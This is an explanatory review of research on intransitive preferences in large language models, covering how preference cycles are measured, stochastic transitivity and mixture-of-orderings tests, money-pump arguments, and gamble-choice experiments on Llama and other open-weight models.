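# Intransitive preferences in large language models, and whether chain-of-thought or added knowledge removes them

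## What a preference cycle is and why it matters

A language model has intransitive preferences when it picks option A over option B, B over a third option C, and C over A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found such a cycle in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment about a self-driving car that cannot avoid hitting someone, and asked which of two people the car should sacrifice. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman and, by a wide margin, the old woman rather than the athlete. The model's answers therefore favour hitting a different person whichever of the three the car is heading for.

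These answers break transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A preference cycle is a closed loop of strict preferences, and preferences that contain one are intransitive. The smallest set in which a cycle can occur is a triad, which is three options compared in all three possible pairs.

### Reading a preference off a model

Researchers mostly use forced choice, in which the prompt names two options and the model must pick one. A single answer is weak evidence of a preference because answers vary from sample to sample and many models have a position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the prompt. Chawla and colleagues therefore took 50 items per topic and gave each model all 1,225 pairs in both orders and four wordings, with random letters as labels, and sampled each prompt repeatedly. They discarded replies that did not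 name one of the two letters. The share of the remaining replies that chose one item over the other estimates the choice probability for that pair.

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama models on choices between gambles. Some of the models not tuned for conversation produced unusable text, so they limited every reply to a single token, which is a word or piece of a word. They ran each question under ten random seeds, for 60,000 trials in all, and started afresh each time so that no choice could influence the next.

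Researchers can measure an open-weight model's preferences without sampling, because they can see the raw score, or logit, that the model gives every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula turns these logits into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) gives the example of a choice between two portfolios, one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, the other with 12% and 20%. If the two answer tokens have logits u(A) and u(B), the odds of A against B are e raised to the power (u(A) − u(B))/τ, where τ is the temperature, a setting for how random the output is. At a temperature of 1, if A's logit is one higher than B's, A gets about 73% of the two labels' combined probability. Buchanan and Foster used repeated samples for closed models, whose logits they could not see.

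*Llama 3.2 1B has non-transitive preferences*, a set of informal slides by Ensign, gives a small example of a cycle in token probabilities. The prompt contained two questions and told the model to answer only one. Since the model nearly always chose the second, Ensign averaged the probabilities over both orders. "What is a problem?" then beat "What is night?" by 0.493 to 0.434, "What is night?" beat "What is a party?" by 0.424 to 0.370, and "What is a party?" beat "What is a problem?" by 0.482 to 0.422. Ensign is cautious about this result because the margins are small, the wording of the prompt may matter, and the cycles did not seem to carry over to larger Llama models.

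A one-token answer shows what the model does by default, before any written reasoning. Buchanan and Foster compare it to fast, associative judgement in people. Song and colleagues concede that restricting models to one token may handicap them, since models that reason first can do better on problems with a correct solution.

It also matters whether a choice has consequences. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show in what they do, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. The two often differ, according to the review of earlier work in *Mind the Gap* (2026). In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models carry out whichever task they had picked. When the tasks were long pieces of professional work, the experimenters cut the output off at 300 tokens,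 but the models could not have known this when they chose. The experimenters measured incoherence as the probability that a randomly drawn triad is cyclic.

### What the word "preference" claims

Researchers in this literature make a modest claim when they attribute preferences to a language model. Wang and colleagues mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, and they set aside whether a model is conscious or feels pleasure. Chawla and colleagues mean that a model behaves as if an ordering had generated its choices, and they make no claim about the mechanism. Song and colleagues study the structure of the output without assuming that a model reasons as people do.

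Even preferences that are consistent in this sense may have little effect on a model's behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to the choices of seven models predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. The preferences also passed the transitivity checks but, as the title indicates, did not become incentives.

The philosopher Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that next-word predictors can't escape preference cycles. Suppose a model's answers reflect probabilities spread over four rankings, listed best first: 0.4 on A-B-C, and 0.2 each on B-C-A, C-A-B and C-B-A. The rankings with A ahead of B add up to 0.6, so a model that always gives its most likely answer picks A over B. B over C and C over A also add up to 0.6 each, so the answers form a cycle even though every ranking is consistent. Goldstein holds that being unable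 to escape such cycles casts doubt on whether these models have beliefs and desires, since on many philosophical accounts only a roughly coherent agent has any.

The claim that cycles are unavoidable seems too strong, at least for a model that always gives its most likely answer. If one ranking has more than half the weight, the model will follow that ranking for every pair, and no cycle will appear. The argument also assumes that the same weights apply to every question, however it is worded. And Goldstein allows that local incoherence is compatible with having beliefs and desires, so whether a model has them depends on how common cycles are.

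### Cycles and utility functions

Transitivity allows one number per option to represent all the pairwise choices. In a finite set of options where every pair has been compared and there are no ties or cycles, each option can be scored by the number of options it beats. If A beats B, then by transitivity A beats B and everything that B beats, so A's score is higher by at least one. The scores therefore form a utility function U, where U(A) > U(B) exactly when A is preferred to B. Only the order of the scores matters, so any other numbers in the same order would also work.

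If A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, no utility function U can represent those preferences. It would have to satisfy U(A) > U(B), U(B) > U(C) and U(C) > U(A), which would make U(A) greater than itself.

If a model has picked one item from every pair, checking every group of three items (a triad) is enough to tell whether its preferences contain a cycle, because any longer cycle contains a three-item one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same reasoning applies to longer cycles. A set of 50 items has 19,600 triads.

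The requirements are stricter for preferences over gambles. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gives four axioms, including transitivity and completeness (the agent can compare any two gambles), that together guarantee an expected-utility representation, in which each outcome has a utility and a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) quotes Donald Davidson's comparison of preference with length. If "longer than" could form a cycle, it would be unclear what it meant to measure length with a number.

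Preference cycles limit how developers can train models. A reward model gives each candidate answer a single score, and training pushes a language model towards high-scoring answers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a pattern of preferences if and only if the pattern is transitive. Cycles also disrupt evaluation. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) traces unstable rankings to intransitive verdicts by language models acting as judges.

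### The money pump

The standard argument that preference cycles are a defect is the money pump. An agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap an option for one it prefers. It starts with A and $10.

| Trade | Agent hands over | Agent receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – (holds A) | $10 |
| 1 | A and $1 | C | $9 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | $8 |
| 3 | B and $1 | A | $7 |

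The agent wanted every trade, but it now holds what it held at the start and has $3 less. It would find a fourth trade as attractive as the first.

This is why the experiment in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) focused on cycles rather than other kinds of incoherence. A model chose between pairs of cards from a game, and a program searched the resulting graph for cycles. The experimenters then asked the model whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove a cycle. Buchanan and Foster point out that when a person delegates purchases or investments to a model, a counterparty who uses the model's cycles as a money pump takes that person's money.

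An agent can prefer A to B without preferring A to B plus a dollar, and *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* argues that there may be no payment small enough for the agent to accept. This is logically correct, but it protects only an agent whose preferences are too weak to be worth the smallest available coin, and a model that chooses between priced goods may well have stronger ones. The discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* raises a different objection, that the agent must gain something from each trade or it would not trade. The reply there is that the agent gives back every gain and ends with strictly less.

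A more serious objection is that the agent may care about its history as well as what it currently holds. Someone who pays $3 for a merry-go-round ride gets off where they got on, but they haven't been cheated, because they paid for the ride itself. If the agent ranks whole sequences of events, then "A all along" and "A, then C, then B, then A again" are different options, and its ranking of them may contain no cycle. Without some limit, this defence could excuse any pattern of choice, and transitivity would rule out nothing. The money pump argument therefore depends on the substantive assumption that the agent cares about what it holds and how much money it has, and that past trades don't change those preferences. This is plausible for most commerce. It is more plausible still for a model that answers each question in a fresh session, as in the experiments of Song and colleagues, because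 the model has no record of earlier trades to care about.

Goldstein observes that within a single conversation, a model can condition on its earlier answers and keep later ones consistent with them, which is another reason a money pump may fail. Philosophers describe a person who does this as a resolute chooser: having openly chosen A over B and B over C, they stay with A when offered C. So a model could be exploitable across many separate sessions even if it is safe within each one.

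### Options that really do go in a circle

Some options really do beat one another in a circle. The psychologist Poddiakov, in *Are mathematicians, physicists and biologists irrational?*, uses four dice designed by the statistician Bradley Efron. Die A has a 4 on four faces and a 0 on two; B has a 3 on every face; C has a 6 on two faces and a 2 on four; D has a 5 on three faces and a 1 on three. A rolls higher than B with probability 2/3, and B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A with the same probability. A gambler who thinks one die is best and always picks it can lose two rolls in three to an opponent who picks second. At $1 a roll, the gambler then loses about 33 cents per roll on average. Poddiakov argues that with such options the money pump works against the person who chooses transitively.

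Cycles like the one among the dice also occur elsewhere. Veit cites the economist Paul Anand's example of sports teams, where a low-ranked side may have the right line-up to beat the champions. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) built lotteries on the same principle as the dice and looked for cycles in people's choices among them. They argue that a preference for the probable winner may be worth acting on even though it cycles. Written answers can also form cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) constructs sets of three responses in which each beats another on a different criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty.

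This doesn't quite refute transitivity, because the gambler prefers a higher chance of winning, and that preference is transitive. Die A wins two times in three against die B but only one time in three against die D, so betting on A is a different prospect in each case. If each die instead paid its face value, the average payoffs would be $2.67, $3, $3.33 and $3, and ranking the dice by average payoff cannot produce a cycle. Whether a cycle of choices is a mistake or a sound strategy therefore depends on the question being answered.

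For language models, then, whether a cycle is clearly an error depends on the topic. Chawla and colleagues also asked which of two cities has more inhabitants and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Those quantities have an order, so a cycle in the answers has to contain an error. If the question is which joke is funnier or whom a car should hit, someone could defend a cycle by appealing to several competing criteria. Veit would go further and deny that any single theory of rationality settles such cases. In his view, whether to require transitivity depends on the purpose of the decision model.

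### Reasoning, added knowledge and other remedies

Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, either because it was prompted to or because it was trained to. It might remove a cycle by getting the model to apply one standard to all three pairs.

Knowledge injection means putting information in the prompt that the model did not produce itself. For isotopes, this could be a table of measured half-lives, from which every pairwise answer follows.

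A post-hoc fix is a remedy applied after a model's main training. It can change the model's prompt, its collected answers or, through further training, its weights. Buchanan and Foster, for example, trained an open model further until its choices matched risk attitudes they had set in advance.

Chain-of-thought should reduce any cycles that come from hasty answers, and added knowledge should reduce any that come from missing facts. Cycles that come from conflicting standards might persist despite both. The question is how far either method removes cycles in practice, and what the remaining ones imply about post-hoc fixes.

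## How a real cycle is told apart from noise

A single observed cycle is weak evidence that a model's preferences are intransitive, because random answers form cycles too. Suppose a model compares options A, B and C in pairs and decides each of the three comparisons by a coin flip. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely patterns of answers. Six correspond to the six possible rankings of the options. The other two are cycles: A over B, B over C, C over A, and the same loop in reverse. Random answers therefore produce a cycle in 25% of triads on average. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of fish, uses this baseline and counts the females' choices as transitive only if significantly more than 75% of triads are transitive.

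A model with a firm ranking still produces cycles if it sometimes errs. Suppose each answer follows the ranking with probability p, independently of the others. Three items then form a cycle if the model errs only on the pair furthest apart in the ranking, or on both of the other pairs but not on that one. The two probabilities are p²(1 − p) and p(1 − p)², which add up to p(1 − p). With an error rate of 10%, an average of 9% of triads would be cyclic, or about 1,760 triads in a set of 50 items.

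Asking each question many times and taking the majority answer removes most of these slips, but it does not help when the model is indifferent. If the model chooses either option in each of the three pairs with probability one half, the majorities are random too, and they form a cycle 25% of the time (ignoring ties) no matter how often each question is asked. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, warn that tests on small samples very often report false violations when choices are close to even.

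### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Since answers vary, researchers restate transitivity as a rule about choice probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

if P(A over B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B over C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A over C) ≥ 1/2.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires that, under the same conditions,

P(A over C) ≥ max{P(A over B), P(B over C)}.

Suppose a model picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 60%. It passes the weak test, because all three majorities fit the ranking A-B-C, but it fails the strong test, which requires A to beat C at least 80% of the time. This failure shows that the choice probabilities don't grow with distance in the ranking, as they would if each option had a fixed value, and it can happen without a cycle.

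The psychologist Amos Tversky made the weak test standard. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he counted a person as preferring A to B if they chose A more than half the time, and held that inconsistency alone could not explain a violation of the weak test. To try to produce violations, he used five gambles that ran in even steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11/24 chance of $4.00 (gamble e). Participants saw the chances only as sectors of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose by payoff when the chances of winning were close and by those chances when they were far apart. Someone who follows this rule picks a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a.

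Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who showed signs of the pattern, and had each of them choose 20 times within each of the ten pairs over five weekly sessions. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. One participant later described the rule almost exactly as Tversky had. When asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

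### Cycles from consistent rankings

Tversky's inference has a gap because a person or model can fail the weak test without ever holding an intransitive preference. Rankings that are each consistent can combine into a cycle, as in Goldstein's example with four rankings. In a simpler case, a model draws one of three rankings with equal probability before each answer and answers according to it.

| Ranking drawn | A over B | B over C | C over A |
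|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | yes | yes | no |
| B-C-A | no | yes | yes |
| C-A-B | yes | no | yes |
| Probability | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A model's choices can form a cycle even when each one comes from a transitive ranking. Suppose that for each question the model draws one of three rankings with equal probability, A > B > C, B > C > A or C > A > B. It then picks A over B two times in three and B over C two times in three, but A over C only one time in three, whereas weak stochastic transitivity would require at least one half. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with a single model's successive answers in place of three voters. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a professor who teaches in three buildings and always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught. Her choices over a term form a cycle even though she applies the same sensible criterion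 every time.

Suppose a model chooses at random among three rankings, A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, with equal probability. If it independently draws a new ranking for each question, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A with probability 2/3 each. All three answers follow this loop with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, and all three reverse it with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27. A simple count would therefore find a third of triads cyclic, against 25% for coin flips. If the model kept one ranking for all three questions, it would never produce a cycle.

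The hypothesis that each answer follows one consistent ranking, but that the ranking varies from answer to answer, is called a mixture of orderings. It can be tested, because no mixture can produce every pattern of choices. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The average number of agreements across many rankings therefore can't exceed two either, which gives the triangle inequality:

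P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The limit of 2 also applies to the loop in reverse. In the example with three rankings, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 2, exactly at the limit. A model that followed the loop 90% of the time on each pair would have a sum of 2.7, which no mixture of orderings could produce. The cycle Ensign found in Llama 3.2 1B, with "What is a problem?" and two other questions, is much milder. If each pair's two probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the sum is about 1.6, so a mixture could account for it.

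A pattern can also pass the weak test and break the triangle inequality. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% and A beats C 70%. The majorities all fit the ranking A, B, C, but the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A sum to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, above the limit of 2. If A ranks above B in 90% of draws and B above C in 90%, both hold in at least 80% of draws, and A ranks above C in all of those. In a mixture of rankings, A would therefore beat C at least 80% of the time.

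For up to five options, checking the triangle inequality in every triad is enough to decide whether some mixture of rankings fits the choice probabilities. Larger sets need further conditions. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) compared seven moral principles in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, so they listed all 5,040 possible rankings and had a program search for weights on them that reproduced the model's choice probabilities.

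Passing the test does not prove that the underlying preferences are transitive. A model that followed the loop in half its draws and the reverse loop in the other half would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time and pass every test described so far. The triangle inequality can identify cycles too strong to come from consistent rankings, but a weaker cycle that passes could still come from intransitive preferences.

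### What happened to the human evidence

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the mixture test to Tversky's data. Six of his eight participants had choice proportions outside what a mixture allows, but the violation was statistically significant for only one. They also cite an earlier reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, which found that only one of Tversky's violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant once the test used the right reference distribution. Of 107 further data sets, each pooled across many people, 12 fell outside the mixture limits. Four of those violations were significant, which is about as many as a 5% error rate would produce.

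A repeat of the experiment tested 18 students without screening them, using Tversky's gambles at updated prices and two new sets of gambles. Of the 54 resulting data sets, 23 fitted a mixture perfectly and two violated it significantly, about the two or three expected by chance. But both violations came from the same student, which fits a real cycle in one person better than two unrelated accidents.

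A test that rarely finds violations may simply be bad at detecting them. Regenwetter and colleagues checked this by simulating 1,000 randomly chosen patterns that no mixture allows, and their test detected 76.6% of them. This is reassuring about violations in general, but less so about mild cycles just past the limit, which are harder to detect. A person who applied Tversky's rule only some of the time might well produce such cycles.

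Some people do seem to have real cycles. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, reanalysed a brain-imaging experiment that had used an index to class 18 of 30 participants as intransitive. When they used models of choice instead, seven participants were best described by a model that allows cycles and 14 by a transitive one, and nine could not be confidently assigned to either. Four of the seven fitted a version of Tversky's rule. Most of the human data are therefore compatible with transitive preferences, and the exceptions are fewer than simple indices suggest.

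The mixture test assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent, which Birnbaum (2011) doubted in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. People remember what they chose, and their tastes may drift during a session. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, objected that his tests of independence had unknown error rates and gave results that did not replicate within the same participant. The dispute largely doesn't apply to language models when every question gets a fresh session, as in the experiments of Song and colleagues.

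Experimenters can sometimes avoid sampling error. Wasson and colleagues read each choice probability directly from the language model's first-token probabilities, so they could check the inequalities without a significance test. When researchers do sample, they often report a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the observed choices under one statistical model divided by their probability under another. Song and colleagues compared each transitive model with one that allows any pattern of choices. They treated a ratio above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, a ratio below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything between as inconclusive.

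### One noisy score or several rankings

Many analyses of pairwise choices assume from the start that no cycle exists. They give each option one score, w, and let the probability of choosing it depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A over B) = F(w(A) − w(B)),

where F rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. In the Bradley–Terry model F is the logistic curve, F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). In the Thurstone model it is the cumulative normal curve. With Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% and A beats C 88%.

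No choice of scores can produce a cycle in these models. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. F never falls as the gap grows, so A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. This property is called strong stochastic transitivity. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) sets out the full hierarchy, in which score models are a special case of strong stochastic transitivity, which is itself a special case of weak stochastic transitivity.

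A language model converts its logits into probabilities with the same logistic curve, but this doesn't rule out cycles. While a score model gives option A the same score against every opponent, a language model computes new logits for each prompt, so A may get a high logit against B and a low one against C.

Some score models are also mixtures of orderings. In Thurstone's model, each option's value is its score plus independent noise, with the same spread for every option. Each draw of these values ranks the options, so the model is such a mixture, with most of the weight on rankings close to the one the scores give. A general mixture can have any weights, including equal weight on A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B and none on the other three rankings, but Thurstone's model can't produce those weights. The table shows the results of the different tests on five triads.

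| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Strong stochastic transitivity | Some mixture of orderings fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | yes | no | no |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | no | no | yes |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | no | no | no |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the example with three rankings gives all three options equal scores and predicts a 50% chance for each option in every pair. In fact, one option in each pair wins 67% of the time, so the cycle shows up only as poor fit, and the scores alone would suggest that the language model is indifferent. More data won't correct this. Larger samples bring out the ranking when answers vary because of noise around one score per option, but when the language model switches between these three rankings, they only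 make the cycle in the majorities more certain. This is why it matters which kind of statistical model predicts held-out answers better, which Chawla and colleagues tested.

### Measuring how cyclic a set of choices is

The most common summary is the share of triads that are cyclic. A triad is transitive exactly when one of its options beats both of the others. An option that beats s others does this in s(s − 1)/2 triads. Adding this up over all options gives the number of transitive triads, and the rest are cyclic.

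In a large set, having 25% of triads cyclic is close to the worst possible score, though readers may take it for a moderate one. The number of cyclic triads is highest when wins are spread as equally as possible among the options. With 50 items, that means 25 of them beat 24 others and 25 beat 25 others, which makes 5,200 of the 19,600 triads cyclic, or 26.5%. A model with cycles in 5% of triads has about a fifth of the rate that coin-flipping would produce.

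Another summary is the smallest share of comparisons that one would have to reverse to remove every cycle, which measures the distance to the nearest consistent ranking. It can differ sharply from the count of cyclic triads. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who ranks 102 options, numbered 0 to 101, from the highest number to the lowest, with one exception. If the exception is that 0 beats 2, there is one cyclic triad. If it is that 0 beats 101, there are 100, because every option in between forms a cycle with those two. In both cases, reversing one of the 5,151 comparisons removes every cycle. The count of triads gives more weight to errors between options far apart in the ranking, which may be desirable because those errors are more surprising, while the share of reversals weights all pairs equally. The share is also harder to compute, because the number of possible rankings grows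 so fast that programs usually only approximate the share for large sets.

Neither measure separates noise from a stable cycle. In the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, each student went through the ten pairs of a gamble set 20 times, which gives 200 triads. One student had cycles in 49 of them, almost exactly the rate expected from coin flips, yet that student's choices fitted a mixture of orderings perfectly. The student whose choices broke the mixture limits on Tversky's gambles had only 29 cyclic triads. Choices near 50% produce many cycles by chance, while a stable cycle among a few options adds little to the count. The share of cyclic triads therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports the choice probabilities, or at least how often the model repeats its own answers.

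### Averaging over presentation orders

Experimenters usually deal with position bias by asking each question in both orders and averaging the results. This works well if the bias is equally strong for every pair. Suppose a model's preference for A over B is worth one logit, so that it would pick A 73% of the time without bias, and being listed first is worth three logits. The model then picks A 98% of the time when A comes first and 12% when it comes second, for an average of 55%. The average has the right direction but makes the preference look much weaker than it is. It also hides that the model's choices depended mostly on position. If each option has a single underlying score, a bias of constant size can't create a cycle in the averages, because the averaged probabilities still depend only on the difference between scores and rise with it.

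If the strength of the bias varies from pair to pair, averaging can create a cycle that neither order contains. In one set of choices in an example from Wasson and colleagues, A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6 and A beats C with 0.9, which fits the ranking A-B-C. In a second set, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which fits B-C-A. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

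Averaging can also hide cycles. If a model follows a loop 90% of the time when options are presented in one order and the reverse loop 90% of the time when they are presented in the other, every average is 50% and passes all the tests. When the test is whether choices fit a mixture of preference orderings, averaging can hide a violation but can't create one, because an average of patterns that each fit a mixture always fits one too.

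Wasson and colleagues found this effect in practice. They gave five language models pairs of moral violations at six levels of severity and tested each level and each order separately. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, swapping the order changed either the ranking or the set of violations. The choices of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did not fit a mixture of orderings in any of its 12 sets (six levels in two orders), but the average of the 12 did. That average combines levels of severity as well as orders, so combining the two orders does not fully explain the misleading fit.

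Song and colleagues added together the counts from both presentation orders before testing for transitivity. A model that chose almost entirely by position would end up near 50% on every pair, so it could pass their test. To rule this out, an experimenter has to test each order separately and check that both give the same ranking.

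## Choice experiments with gambles and prices

Experimenters often test transitivity with simple gambles, each with a prize and a chance of winning it, because they can change one number, leave the rest of the question alone, and compare a model's answers with those of people who faced the same choice. In their 2025 study of ten Llama models, Song and colleagues used five sets of five gambles, three from Tversky's work and two from a 2014 experiment on people. In every set, the prize falls as the chance of winning rises. In four sets, the gamble with the best chance of winning also has the highest expected value, which is the prize multiplied by the probability of winning it. In the fifth, that gamble has the lowest expected value. A model that always picked the higher expected value would reverse its ranking in the fifth set, but it wouldn't produce a cycle in any of them.

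Song and colleagues worded each question in six ways, giving the chance as a fraction or a percentage and the prize as a bare number, with a dollar sign or with the word "dollars". Each model answered every pair 20 times per wording, ten times in each order. They then computed 600 Bayes factors, two for each combination of model, gamble set and wording. One was for weak stochastic transitivity and the other for a mixture of orderings.

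Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture model and one against weak stochastic transitivity. The language models' choices violated the mixture model in 10 of 300 data sets (3.3%), close to the two of 54 (3.7%) for the students tested by Regenwetter and colleagues, who also made 20 choices per pair. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different statistical tests.

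All 11 violations came from chat or instruct models, which developers have trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. Seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and none came from the five base models, which are trained only to continue text. Song and colleagues suggest that the extra training may be responsible, because it prioritizes aims such as helpfulness and safety and may make answers more variable, but they can't settle this hypothesis with their data.

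### Base models and instruct models

A less interesting explanation is that the base models had few preferences that could be inconsistent. If they chose mostly by the position of the options, pooling the two orders would leave them near 50% on every pair. The three probabilities around a loop would then add up to about 1.5, well under the mixture limit of 2.

The Bayes factors also tend to favour the mixture, because when data fit both a mixture and weak stochastic transitivity, a Bayes factor favours the narrower prediction. For five options, 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and only 5% fit a mixture. If every set of choice probabilities is equally likely beforehand, a Bayes factor can favour a mixture by up to about 20 to 1, but weak stochastic transitivity by only about 8 to 1. This makes it unsurprising that the mixture came out ahead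 for nine of the ten models.

A larger follow-up, *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026), supports this explanation. It tested 20 open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Google on the same gambles, this time reading the choice probabilities from the first token and averaging them over the two orders. Each model faced 30 combinations of gamble set and wording, and it passed a combination only if all ten triads met the condition.

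| Average passes out of 30 | Base models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| Mixture of orderings | 28.5 | 24.9 |

Instruct models more often had a consistent majority ranking, while base models more often stayed within the mixture limits. This would be expected if base models' choice rates are closer to 50%, where a tiny shift can flip a majority but can't violate the triangle inequality. So further training does not simply make preferences less transitive, and the 2025 finding seems to depend on the test used.

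The mixture test also becomes easier to pass as the temperature rises. Suppose a model's choices follow a loop 80% of the time on each of three pairs at a temperature of 1. The three probabilities sum to 2.4, which no mixture can produce. At a temperature of 2, the gaps between logits are halved, so odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1. Each probability falls to 2/3 and the sum to 2, which a mixture allows, although the model's most likely choices still form the same loop. In the 2026 experiment, the average number of mixture passes rose from 25.2 at a temperature of 0.2 to 28.1 at 2.0. Song and colleagues attribute this to choices drifting towards 50/50, not to greater coherence.

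In the 2025 results, eight of the 11 violations occurred when the prompt gave the chance of winning as a percentage. This pattern reversed in the larger sample of 20 models, where the pass rate on the weak test was 78% with percentages and 70% with fractions.

### The lexicographic semiorder

Tversky expected some of his participants to follow a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match. A semiorder is an ordering that ignores differences below some threshold. Here the rule picks the gamble with the better chance of winning if the chances differ by more than the threshold, and otherwise the one with the bigger prize.

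| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5.00 | 7/24 | $1.46 |
| B | $4.75 | 8/24 | $1.58 |
| C | $4.50 | 9/24 | $1.69 |
| D | $4.25 | 10/24 | $1.77 |
| E | $4.00 | 11/24 | $1.83 |

Suppose the threshold is 2/24. A and C differ by 2/24 in their chance of winning, so the rule ignores the gap and picks A for its larger prize. C and D differ by 1/24, so it picks C for the same reason. A and D differ by 3/24, which exceeds the threshold, so it picks D for its better chance. These choices form a cycle, with A chosen over C, C over D, and D over A. Across all ten pairs, each gamble beats two others, which makes five of the ten triads cyclic, the most possible with five options. A threshold of 1/24 or 3/24 produces three cyclic triads. If the threshold is so low that every gap counts, or so high that none does, the rule ranks the gambles by a single attribute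 and the cycles disappear.

Each of these choices looks sensible by itself. Tversky gives the example of an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer hires the candidate with the higher IQ score if the two scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise hires the more experienced candidate.

Tversky's discs gave his participants a similar reason to ignore small gaps, but the language models saw the chances as digits. Nothing prevented a model from telling 7/24 from 8/24, and a single multiplication would have given it the expected value, though a first-token answer leaves no room to write that multiplication out. (*Sparks of Rationality* instead puts transitivity and the other expected-utility axioms to reasoning models.)

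### Whether the models' cycles fit the rule

The 20 models produced 330 cyclic triads out of 6,000, or 5.5%. Of these, 222 ran in the direction the semiorder predicts and 108 ran the other way. Random errors should split about evenly, so the two-to-one ratio suggests some structure. The pattern is less convincing model by model. Fourteen models had more cycles in the predicted direction, five had more in the opposite direction, and one had none. If each of the 19 models with cycles were equally likely to have more in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Many of the models also belong to the same families, so the 19 aren't independent.

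The number of cycles is a bigger problem for the semiorder than their direction. A model that applied the rule strictly, with a threshold within each set's range, would produce between 90 and 150 cyclic triads out of 300. Qwen 3 30B came closest with 54 in the predicted direction, and the other 19 models averaged about nine. The rule therefore describes at most a tendency in some models. The direction of the cycles does not identify the rule either, because a model that weighed both attributes but underweighted small gaps in probability would produce cycles in the same direction.

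Neither size nor instruction training explains which direction a model's cycles tend to run. Among the Llama 2 base models, the number of cycles grew with size, from 5 to 28 to 32, and most ran in the predicted direction. In the base version of Llama 3 70B, 15 of 17 cycles ran in the opposite direction.

Song and colleagues call the predicted direction "human-aligned", which is an overstatement. The direction matches the choices of the participants Tversky selected, but Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices are compatible with any lexicographic semiorder.

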